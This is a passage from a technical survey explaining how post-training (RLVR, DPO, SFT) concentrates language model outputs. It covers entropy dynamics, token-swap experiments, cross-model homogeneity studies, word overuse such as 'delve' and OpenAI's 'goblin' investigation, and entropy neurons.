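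The direction of these effects depends on whether one token dominates the distribution. At the start of training on GSM8K, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions, and this share rose to 92% after 360 steps. When training started from an untrained network with a nearly uniform output distribution, random rewards left entropy roughly constant.

Random rewards can also raise entropy without clipping. In the simulations in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), this happened only when the distribution was already highly skewed. The first-order proof doesn't rule this out, because random steps that average to zero can still change the average entropy. For example, two answers whose logits differ by 4 have an entropy of 0.090 nats. If random updates change the difference to 3 or 5 with equal probability, the average entropy rises to 0.116 nats. If the logits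 start out equal, a move in either direction lowers the entropy.

When Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with real rewards, removing the upper limit slowed the loss of entropy but didn't stop it. They trained the model three times with each setting and tested it on four sets of competition problems.

| Clipping | At least one of 32 attempts correct | Average accuracy |
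|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Upper limit removed | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| Lower limit removed | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems in 32 attempts without lowering its average accuracy. The gain is uncertain because the share of problems solved in 32 attempts had a standard deviation of about 3 to 5 percentage points across runs. But the result suggests that some of the loss of variety under RLVR comes from an algorithm setting and isn't necessary for accuracy. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 to reduce this loss.

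Park and colleagues also use falling entropy to explain why random rewards improved maths scores in earlier work. This can only be part of the explanation, because entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, but the improvement was clear only in Qwen and small or absent in the other two.

### The squeezing effect in DPO

DPO tries to raise the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one, but both often become less likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace this to what a softmax does when training pushes an answer down. Reversing the sign in the earlier formula gives

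$$\delta z = \alpha\,(p - e_k)$$

with α now positive. The rejected answer's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its probability. The favourite's logit rises most, so the favourite can take probability from answers that the training never mentioned. The table shows the result of one large step, with α equal to 1.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
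| After pushing down C | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down A | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Pushing down C lowers its probability by only 0.04, but A gains 0.10, mostly from B. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that in a simple softmax classifier, the most likely of the other answers always gains probability, and they show that the effect is generally stronger when the distribution is more concentrated or the rejected answer is less likely. Pushing down the most likely answer has a much milder effect, and both alternatives gain.

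This explains why the source of the rejected replies matters. Replies sampled from the model being trained are usually fairly likely under its distribution, but a reply from another model may be very unlikely. Lowering the probability of such an unlikely reply mostly raises the probability of whatever was already most likely.

DPO also pushes the preferred reply up. When the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, the two pushes cancel for every other token, so no squeeze occurs. Once the replies diverge, each later position receives only one of the pushes, so squeezing can occur in the rest of the rejected reply.

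To test the theory, Ren and Sutherland trained six Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probabilities of many kinds of reply to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the preferred replies, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both became less likely, although the gap between preferred and rejected replies grew as intended.

The missing probability had moved to the most likely next token at each position of the preferred replies. In one model, the summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred replies themselves from −130 to −90. The rise in the top tokens shows that the next-token distributions became more concentrated. It doesn't show that one complete reply took all the probability, because the top tokens don't necessarily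 form a sensible reply when put together.

The theory also predicts that DPO does less damage if the rejected replies start out more likely. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected replies before DPO. Before DPO, judges preferred this model's replies over the ordinary version's slightly less than half the time. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. Other replies also lost probability more slowly, as predicted.

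*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a more general account of squeezing. It attributes the effect to updates that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimizer that dampens them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to GRPO, which also lowers the probability of some replies but generates new replies as the model changes.

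It is less certain that squeezing explains the loss of diversity in large released models. Olmo 3's reasoning version lost little semantic diversity during DPO, even though squeezing should have been strong there because the rejected replies came from a much smaller model. Squeezing might mainly affect wording, or SFT may have left little diversity for it to remove.

### How updates spread to other prompts

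The calculations so far treat each prompt separately, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Ren and Sutherland measured the consequences for SFT. Training on a reply raised the probability of similar replies at first, then lowered it as more probability moved to the trained reply. Scrambled sequences of words became less likely throughout training. A reply from one training example also became more likely as an answer to unrelated questions, because training had directly raised its probability as an answer to its own question.

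Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, applies a similar analysis to reinforcement learning. A network represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which the output layer turns into logits. If the feature vectors for two texts point in similar directions, a change to the output layer that favours a token after one text will also favour it after the other. The average cosine similarity between feature vectors, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.61 in a Pythia model and 0.66 in a Qwen2.5 model.

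Tomihari proves that if no two feature vectors point in opposing directions, this part of a rewarded update always raises the sampled token most, whatever the other text is. Tomihari offers this as a reason why reinforcement learning makes models more confident. But by Wang and colleagues' condition, raising a token lowers entropy only where that token is already fairly likely, and where it is rare, the same update would spread the distribution out. The proof also omits one of the two ways an update affects other prompts, which is by changing the feature vectors themselves.

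Even so, training on other prompts could create a preference for 17 through this kind of spillover, though neither study tested this.

### Most next-token distributions barely change under RLVR

A model can improve greatly at maths while most of its next-token distributions stay nearly the same. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR versions trained by other developers, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO. For each RLVR model, they took its replies to problems from the AIME, an American maths competition, and computed its next-token distribution and the base model's at every position.

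The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference by averaging the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

The measure probably makes the models look more alike than they are, because Meng and colleagues applied top-p truncation at 0.7, to match the sampler, before comparing distributions. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.75 and the RLVR model gives it 0.99, truncation leaves only that token in both distributions, and the divergence is zero. They repeated the analysis without this truncation on problems from the following year and again found large changes at only a small share of positions.

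Token distributions changed most near the start of a reply, and the changes rose slightly again near the end, where a model formats its answer and stops. Digits, operators and other parts of equations mostly stayed the same. Context mattered more than the token itself. "The" was one of the most common tokens at positions that changed, but in most places where it occurred, the distribution hardly changed. SimpleRL mainly changed positions where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO also overrode some confident predictions.

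SFT on 42,000 examples changed the same base model's distributions much more widely. The changes appeared throughout its replies and more often favored tokens that had been unlikely under the base model. Part of this difference may come from the data rather than the training method. RLVR trains on the model's own replies, which are already likely under its distribution, while the SFT examples came from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek R1. SFT on the model's own correct replies would be a fairer comparison.

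### New choices among existing candidates

Even where RLVR changed the distribution substantially, it mostly shifted probability among tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, Meng and colleagues found that the RLVR model's top token was also the base model's top token about 30% of the time. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's new top choices had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

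The clipping limit also affected these choices. The researchers trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model with DAPO, using upper limits of 1.2 and 1.28. Training with the 1.2 limit changed fewer positions, but the largest changes were bigger and the model ended up with less entropy. Training with the 1.28 limit more often promoted tokens that the base model had considered unlikely, as one would expect if the upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens.

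In checkpoints from the 1.28 run, the largest divergences grew faster than the rest as training went on, so the changes became more concentrated in a small set of positions.

### Swapping tokens between the models

Large changes in probability don't necessarily affect accuracy, so Meng and colleagues tested their effect by swapping tokens between the base model and the RLVR model. In the forward test, the base model generates the reply, but wherever the two models' distributions diverge by more than a threshold, the token comes from the RLVR model instead. The base model then continues from there. In the reverse test, the RLVR model generates the reply, and the tokens at high-divergence positions come from the base model.

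The table gives the accuracy before and after the swaps and the average number of tokens changed per reply, not counting swaps where both models would have picked the same token.

| Model and test | Base model with RLVR choices | Tokens changed | RLVR model with base choices | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8% to over 25% | 38 (3.9%) | 26% to under 8.3% | 29 (5.0%) |
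| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5% to over 14% | 13 (1.5%) | 13% to under 4% | 31 (4.7%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8% to over 44% | 280 (7.8%) | 45% to under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5% to over 33% | 230 (6.5%) | 32% to under 4.5% | 181 (9.9%) |

Swapping a small share of the tokens was enough to transfer or erase almost all of the improvement. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, and even the first few had an effect. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a reader, but they led the models into different lines of reasoning.

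These experiments give much stronger evidence than the divergences alone, because they change the tokens and observe what follows. But the RLVR model has to be available at every position to determine where to intervene and which token to use. With DAPO, it supplied an average of 280 changed tokens per reply on AIME 2024, so the experiments don't show that the base model needs only a few hints.

Meng and colleagues also tried to use the finding to improve training. In one run they gave more weight to the tokens whose distributions were changing most, and in another to those changing least. Average accuracy on three maths tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1% in the first run and to 44.9% in the second. Since the two opposite changes helped about equally, the result doesn't show that training should focus on the tokens that change most.

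### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. RLVR models did better with one attempt, but base models did better when *k* was large.

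Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After RLVR, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, average success rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model would solve both about 99% of the time, while the RLVR model would still solve only the first. According to Tomihari's summary, Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR reweights existing solutions without expanding the model's reasoning capacity.

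The policy-gradient calculation gives a reason to expect such a pattern. Training reinforces the correct solutions that the model samples most often. The model may never sample a rare solution, and updates on other replies can reduce that solution's probability further.

In reply to Yue and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* for checking the reasoning as well as the final answer, because a model can reach a correct answer by luck or through faulty reasoning. A lucky success becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

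Another reply is that the runs were too short or too restrictive. *ProRL* (2025) used longer training with a higher upper clipping limit and a KL penalty, and Park and colleagues cite it as evidence that RLVR can produce abilities the base model lacks. Their own results show that clipping affects how many problems a model solves in 32 attempts. However, their table compares only RLVR models and leaves out the model before training, so it can't show that any of them gained new abilities.

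In the Olmo 3 programming results, one RLVR model solved far more HumanEval problems on its first attempt than the base model did in 16, which is also evidence against the view that training simply redistributes probability. But 16 attempts would often miss a solution that the base model produces 1% of the time, and some of the gain could come from learning to write the program in the form the test expects.

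*Sparse but Critical* is some of the newest evidence, and both sides can cite it. At the level of single tokens, it supports redistribution, since RLVR rarely promoted a token to which the base model gave very low probability. Meng and colleagues describe the better lines of reasoning as accessible to the base model, but they also note that the rare promotions may matter and that they were more common in the stronger DAPO model.

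Small changes in token probabilities can also compound into a very large change in the probability of a complete reply. If a solution depends on 38 choices and the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at each one, it gets all 38 right about once in 275 billion attempts. Its chance of solving the problem may be higher, because other sequences may also lead to the right answer. But a particular solution can be too rare to find by sampling even when each of its tokens is plausible.

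The softmax gives every sequence some probability, so RLVR can't produce a reply that was impossible before. Whether a solution is new in practice depends on how many attempts the base model would need to reach it. On the evidence so far, RLVR with ordinary clipping probably mostly reweights solutions the base model can reach in a practical number of attempts. The evidence doesn't establish this for every run, especially long runs that preserve entropy.

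### Changes in weights and changes in computation

We can know which probabilities moved, and why the gradient moved them, without knowing what changed inside the network. Suppose two tokens go from equal probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, which requires a logit difference of 2.2. Training could have raised the first token's logit, lowered the second's, or amplified a small difference that earlier layers already computed, and the ratio between the two probabilities would be the same in all three cases.

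Measurements of the weights narrow this down only slightly. Meng and colleagues computed a normalized measure of total weight change for two models, using the same amount of data and number of steps for each method. It was about 0.0014 for RLVR in both models, compared with 0.0035 and 0.0094 for SFT. Tomihari found that during reinforcement learning, the output layer approached its final values sooner than the other layers. That comparison scales each part of the network by its own total change, so it shows when the output layer changed but not how much it contributed to the new probabilities. Measuring that contribution would require restoring the old weights or activations in one part of the network at a time and checking whether the old probabilities return.

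## Repeated words and answers in deployed chatbots

Companies that run commercial chatbots usually keep the weights private, so outside researchers can't restore old weights or swap tokens. The companies also rarely publish training data or rewards, and they often withhold token probabilities, so outsiders have to work from sampled text. Samples are enough to show that chatbots repeat themselves and overuse certain words, but finding the cause requires more access. This is why the most detailed account so far is OpenAI's own investigation of its models' overuse of the word "goblin".

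### What outsiders can observe

Small samples can identify a model's most common answer well but often miss rare ones. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from about 60% of samples of 50 replies, and one with a probability of nearly 6% is still missing from 5%.

Researchers are also losing control of the sampler. According to its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic removed temperature, top-p and top-k from the newest version of its API in October 2026. Older API versions still accept these settings for older models, but accept only the default values for Claude 4.7 and later, including Claude Fable 5.2, which launched in November. Anthropic recommends guiding the model with prompts instead.

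The settings that OpenAI's models support vary by model. *Create chat completion*, an OpenAI reference page for developers, warns that newer reasoning models in particular may not support every setting. Users on OpenAI's forum have quoted the resulting errors. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, GPT-5 nano rejects a temperature of 0.1 because it supports only the default of 1. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, an error message says that reasoning models don't return log-probabilities, although one user did get some from GPT-5.1. A post in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* says that more of the reasoning models now accept temperature when reasoning is switched off. These reports don't establish which settings the GPT-6 models accept.

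When a chatbot's temperature is fixed, researchers can still measure what most users see. But they can't test, as West and Potts did with open models, whether a higher temperature would bring back missing answers. Unless the company says what its default sampler does, they also can't tell how much of the concentration comes from the sampler.

Other methods of testing models are disappearing too. Ansari switched off Qwen3's reasoning to measure its direct answers, but nobody can do this with Claude Fable 5.2, whose reasoning is always on, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Ansari also got tuned models to start with a number by beginning their replies for them, but Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject such requests. Companies also retire models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered 47 every time in Jang and colleagues' test, left Anthropic's own API on November 30, 2026.

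### Similar replies within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition on requests that people had sent to chatbots in *Artificial Hivemind*. They selected 26,070 open-ended English requests, such as asking for a motto or a product description, from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They drew 50 replies to each of 100 requests from more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The main analysis covers 25 of the models.

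The replies were compared by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's replies to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of replies, which mostly answer different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models' replies to the same request were nearly as similar, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Some wording matched exactly. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

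Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which drops tokens whose probability is too far below the top token's. Even then, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8, so the original sampler settings were not the main reason for the high scores. The researchers suggest that shared data or training on other models' outputs could make models alike, but they didn't test either. They didn't include base models, so the study can't show how much of the similarity existed before post-training.

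In the part of the study that bears on training, the researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and compared them with scores from six reward models. The scores correlated less closely with the ratings among replies that people rated about equally. If a reward model scores equally good replies differently, training with a small β could strongly favour one of them. But correlations usually fall when the range of ratings narrows, even if the reward model is no less accurate, so the drop alone is weak evidence of a fault.

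### What embedding similarity misses

Two replies to the same request share a topic, a language and often a format, so their embeddings will be similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this similarity in replies from 43 of the original models. For pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 when a language model labelled the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering method separated them. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so a reply comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief can pass that threshold. But the original study's same-request pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity.

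Counting ideas gives clearer evidence of concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies, and in 90.2% of the original study's replies to a similar request. Two replies drawn at random would both mention a river about 65% of the time in the newer set and 81% in the older one.

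However, time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody has yet collected a matched set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Prompts that asked for unusual metaphors reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable replies from 48% to about 34%, averaged over the topics. The effective number of ideas didn't clearly rise. Prompting produced alternatives without retraining, as it did when Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once.

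Embeddings also capture only part of how alike two texts seem to a reader. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), three people rated each of 90 pairs of replies for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and 0.14 with the ratings of form. A method that matches individual sentences correlated at 0.61 with the ratings of meaning. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

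The researchers then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests with 25 measures, four of which appear in the table. They calculated three average distances: between one model's replies to the same request, between different models' replies to the same request, and between random pairs of replies. The score is 1 if different models' replies are as close as one model's own, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

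| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Different models tend to say similar things in different words, and each has its own way of opening a reply. Qiu and colleagues also followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Replies from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while replies from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. In two post-training pipelines, each model's distinctive habits appeared during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then strengthened some and weakened others.

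### The range of claims about a topic

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measures epistemic diversity, meaning how many different claims a model makes about factual subjects. The researchers put 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, into 200 prompt templates based on real users' requests. They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, each with and without web pages added to the prompt. A language model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and a classifier grouped claims that implied each other.

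The diversity score is $e^H$, where *H* is the entropy in nats over the groups. Four equally common claims score 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the score is about 2.6. Since a larger sample usually contains more rare claims, the researchers shrank the samples until each covered about the same share of the claims its source would make.

Every model scored lower than a set of up to 40 Google results per topic. The search results averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 averaged by the best model, GPT-5. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample covered less of the available claims than the models' samples did. Adding web pages to the prompt raised a model's score by about 657 on average, from about 940.

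Smaller models made more varied claims. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones scored about 219 higher and large ones about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and therefore repeat the same material. Springer and colleagues similarly found that larger tuned models write less varied stories. But the score includes false claims as well as true ones, so errors may explain part of the small models' lead.

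In Wright and colleagues' study, newer models scored higher than older ones in every family except Qwen. This is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding that models increasingly repeat themselves, because the two studies measured different things. Qiu and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt, whereas Wright and colleagues pooled replies to 200 prompts per topic. Their total implies about one reply for each combination of prompt, model and setting. A model that always gave the same reply to a given prompt could therefore still score well if its replies differed between prompts. The higher scores may mean that newer models respond more to a prompt's wording, while the output distribution for each prompt is as concentrated as before. Wright and colleagues also tested no base models, so their results can't show whether post-training caused either trend.

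### Where overused words come from

The frequency of "delves" in biomedical abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had become more common without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT also overused. To test for overuse, they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries, then compared word counts in the new abstracts and the originals.

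If ChatGPT had reproduced the word frequencies in its pretraining text, these words should be about as common in that text as in its output. Juzek and Ward found them far rarer in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's writing, and not especially common in any of several national varieties of English. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, and it doesn't cover the replies OpenAI used for SFT.

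Open models let researchers compare text from before and after tuning. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the tuned version used it 51.4 times. For "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of these were also significantly more frequent than in the abstracts' actual second halves.

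Something after pretraining must therefore have raised these words' probabilities. Typicality bias is an unlikely cause, since it favours text to which the base model already assigns high probability, and the base version rarely used these words. Juzek and Ward suspect the preference data, but the tuned version had also gone through SFT, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

To test whether raters favour the words that the tuned model tends to use, they made 30 pairs of abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair had the same subject and similar lengths, but one contained many more of these words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. After they excluded careless responses, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of these words.

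Even this small preference could matter in training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With a β of 0.05, that difference would multiply the odds of the preferred abstract by almost 7.

The evidence for the preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test is significant (*p* < 0.01), but it treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but tested its estimate of 52.4% against zero instead of 50%. The standard error works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. In pairs where the word-heavy abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose use had increased most, only 46.6% of ratings favoured that abstract. People may have learned to associate the word with AI,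 as participants in an earlier experiment seemed to have done with "delve".

Evidence from Mandarin chatbots suggests that preference training doesn't always make models overuse a construction. *Not X, but When* (2026) counts uses of "not X but Y" in answers to the same prompts. Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human writing. Across 12 open checkpoints, including base, SFT and DPO versions, the rate ranged from 0 to 1.41, with ten below 0.5. The open models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the difference could come from size, data or a later stage of training.

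### How OpenAI traced the goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI investigated its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in metaphors. The company could examine training data and rewards that outsiders can't see.

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked ChatGPT's replies for verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since GPT-5.1's launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't consider the increases alarming at the time.

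Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in replies that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy added an instruction to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. It accounted for 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per reply with Nerdy as without it. The instruction explained some of this, but mentions had also risen from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

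The company then audited the rewards with the help of Codex, its coding agent. Among replies that models wrote during reinforcement learning, it compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the replies containing either word.

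That reward applied only when the prompt included the Nerdy instruction, so it didn't immediately explain the goblins in other replies. During training, OpenAI tracked how often goblins were mentioned in replies to prompts with and without the instruction, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Training on prompts with the instruction had apparently also changed replies to prompts without it, because the same weights produce both.

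SFT could then reinforce the habit. Developers reuse replies from reinforcement learning as SFT examples, so a word that the reward favours can end up in the examples the model is later trained to imitate. The model then writes the word more often, so more of the replies available for reuse contain it. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

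OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex to suppress these mentions.

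The audit is strong evidence that the Nerdy reward contributed, because it compared replies to the same tasks. GPT-5.5 shows that the habit could persist without the personality setting. But OpenAI doesn't report training two otherwise identical models with and without the reward, so the size of the reward's effect is unknown. OpenAI also doesn't show how much the SFT examples added. The published figures are relative, so they don't show how often replies mentioned goblins.

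The investigation found a cause in training but did not identify the computation in the network that produces the word. The matching increases with and without the Nerdy instruction could come from a single change shared by all prompts. If training raises a rare token's logit by 1 in every context, its probability grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each, even if the starting probabilities differ widely. Separate changes of similar size in different parts of the network would also fit the figures. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to alter the network's activity under both kinds of prompt and measure the probability of "goblin" each time.

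## Network components that set how concentrated the output is

Researchers with access to models' weights have found an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was, and neurons that act like a temperature setting. Altering either one changes the entropy of the output. But base models contain both, and nobody has shown that post-training concentrates the output mainly by changing them.

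### From the residual stream to the logits

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token it processes. This list, called the residual stream, has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work. Each layer adds to the stream through its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons that use only the numbers at the current position. Each neuron has an output vector that is the same for every text. The neuron computes a single number, its activation, which depends on what the model is reading, and adds the output vector multiplied by that number to the stream.

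After the last layer, a normalization step divides the stream by a measure of its size. A matrix called the unembedding, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, then produces the logits. Leaving out some learned constants, the logit of token *v* is

$$z_v = \frac{w_v \cdot x}{s(x)}$$

where *x* is the final residual stream, *s*(*x*) is its size and $w_v$ is the token's row.

Because of the division, a neuron can change the logits without favouring any token. Suppose it adds a vector at right angles to every row of the unembedding. The numerator stays the same for every token, but *x* gets longer, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. If the length of *x* grows from 3 to 5, a gap of 4 between the two highest logits shrinks to 2.4, and the odds between those tokens fall from about 55 to 1 to about 11 to 1. A temperature of 5/3 would have the same effect, but a sampler normally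 uses one temperature for the whole reply, while the neuron's activation can change at every token.

### Entropy neurons

Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 models that had large output vectors but hardly any direct effect on the logits. Training usually penalizes large weights, so these vectors should have shrunk if they had no use. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that these "entropy neurons" affect the output through normalization.

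Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream that barely affect any logit, even though the unembedding maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits and could use every direction. The six entropy neurons they studied write almost entirely in the directions that barely affect the logits.

The researchers tested the mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average value and measuring how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test while keeping the number that normalization divides by at its original value. This removed much of the entropy neurons' effect on loss but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where most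 of the effect must happen some other way.

When the same 100 tokens appear twice in a row, GPT-2 Small predicts the second copy with high confidence, and the activations of several entropy neurons change substantially. Capping one of these neurons at its average activation in the first copy reduced the output entropy by up to 70%. Attention heads that detect repetition drive this neuron. When the researchers disabled three of those heads, its activation fell almost to its level in the first copy. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right and greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

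These tests used only exact repetition, as *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied a related case, prompts that contradict what the model learned in training, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 with averages. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's knowledge, 2.5% switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Of the answers that had come from the model's knowledge, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

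The effect is small, but it shows that the comparison with temperature isn't exact. Tighidet and colleagues used greedy decoding, which a change in temperature can't affect, so the neurons must sometimes change which token ranks first.

Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group, token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the output distribution toward or away from overall token frequencies. Because these neurons change some logits more than others, they can also change which token is most probable.

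### Removing normalization

If entropy neurons work through normalization, they should have no effect in a network without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such networks from GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They made each normalization layer divide by a constant instead of by the varying size of its input. They changed one layer at a time and fine-tuned the model between changes so that it could adapt. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy by the same amount but kept its normalization.

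The same neurons in GPT-2 Medium had the largest output vectors and the most uniform effect on the logits in all three versions. Fixing the top three at their average activations lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1% in the original, but changed neither in the version without normalization. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because removing normalization kept the neurons and removed only their route to the logits.

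The version without normalization was also overconfident. Its entropy was 2.53 nats, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons probably doesn't explain all of this. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three neurons in the control lowered its entropy to that of the version without normalization, but their losses still differed by 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, the largest model, disabling the top three neurons had the opposite effect on confidence to that seen in smaller models.

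### The same neurons before and after post-training

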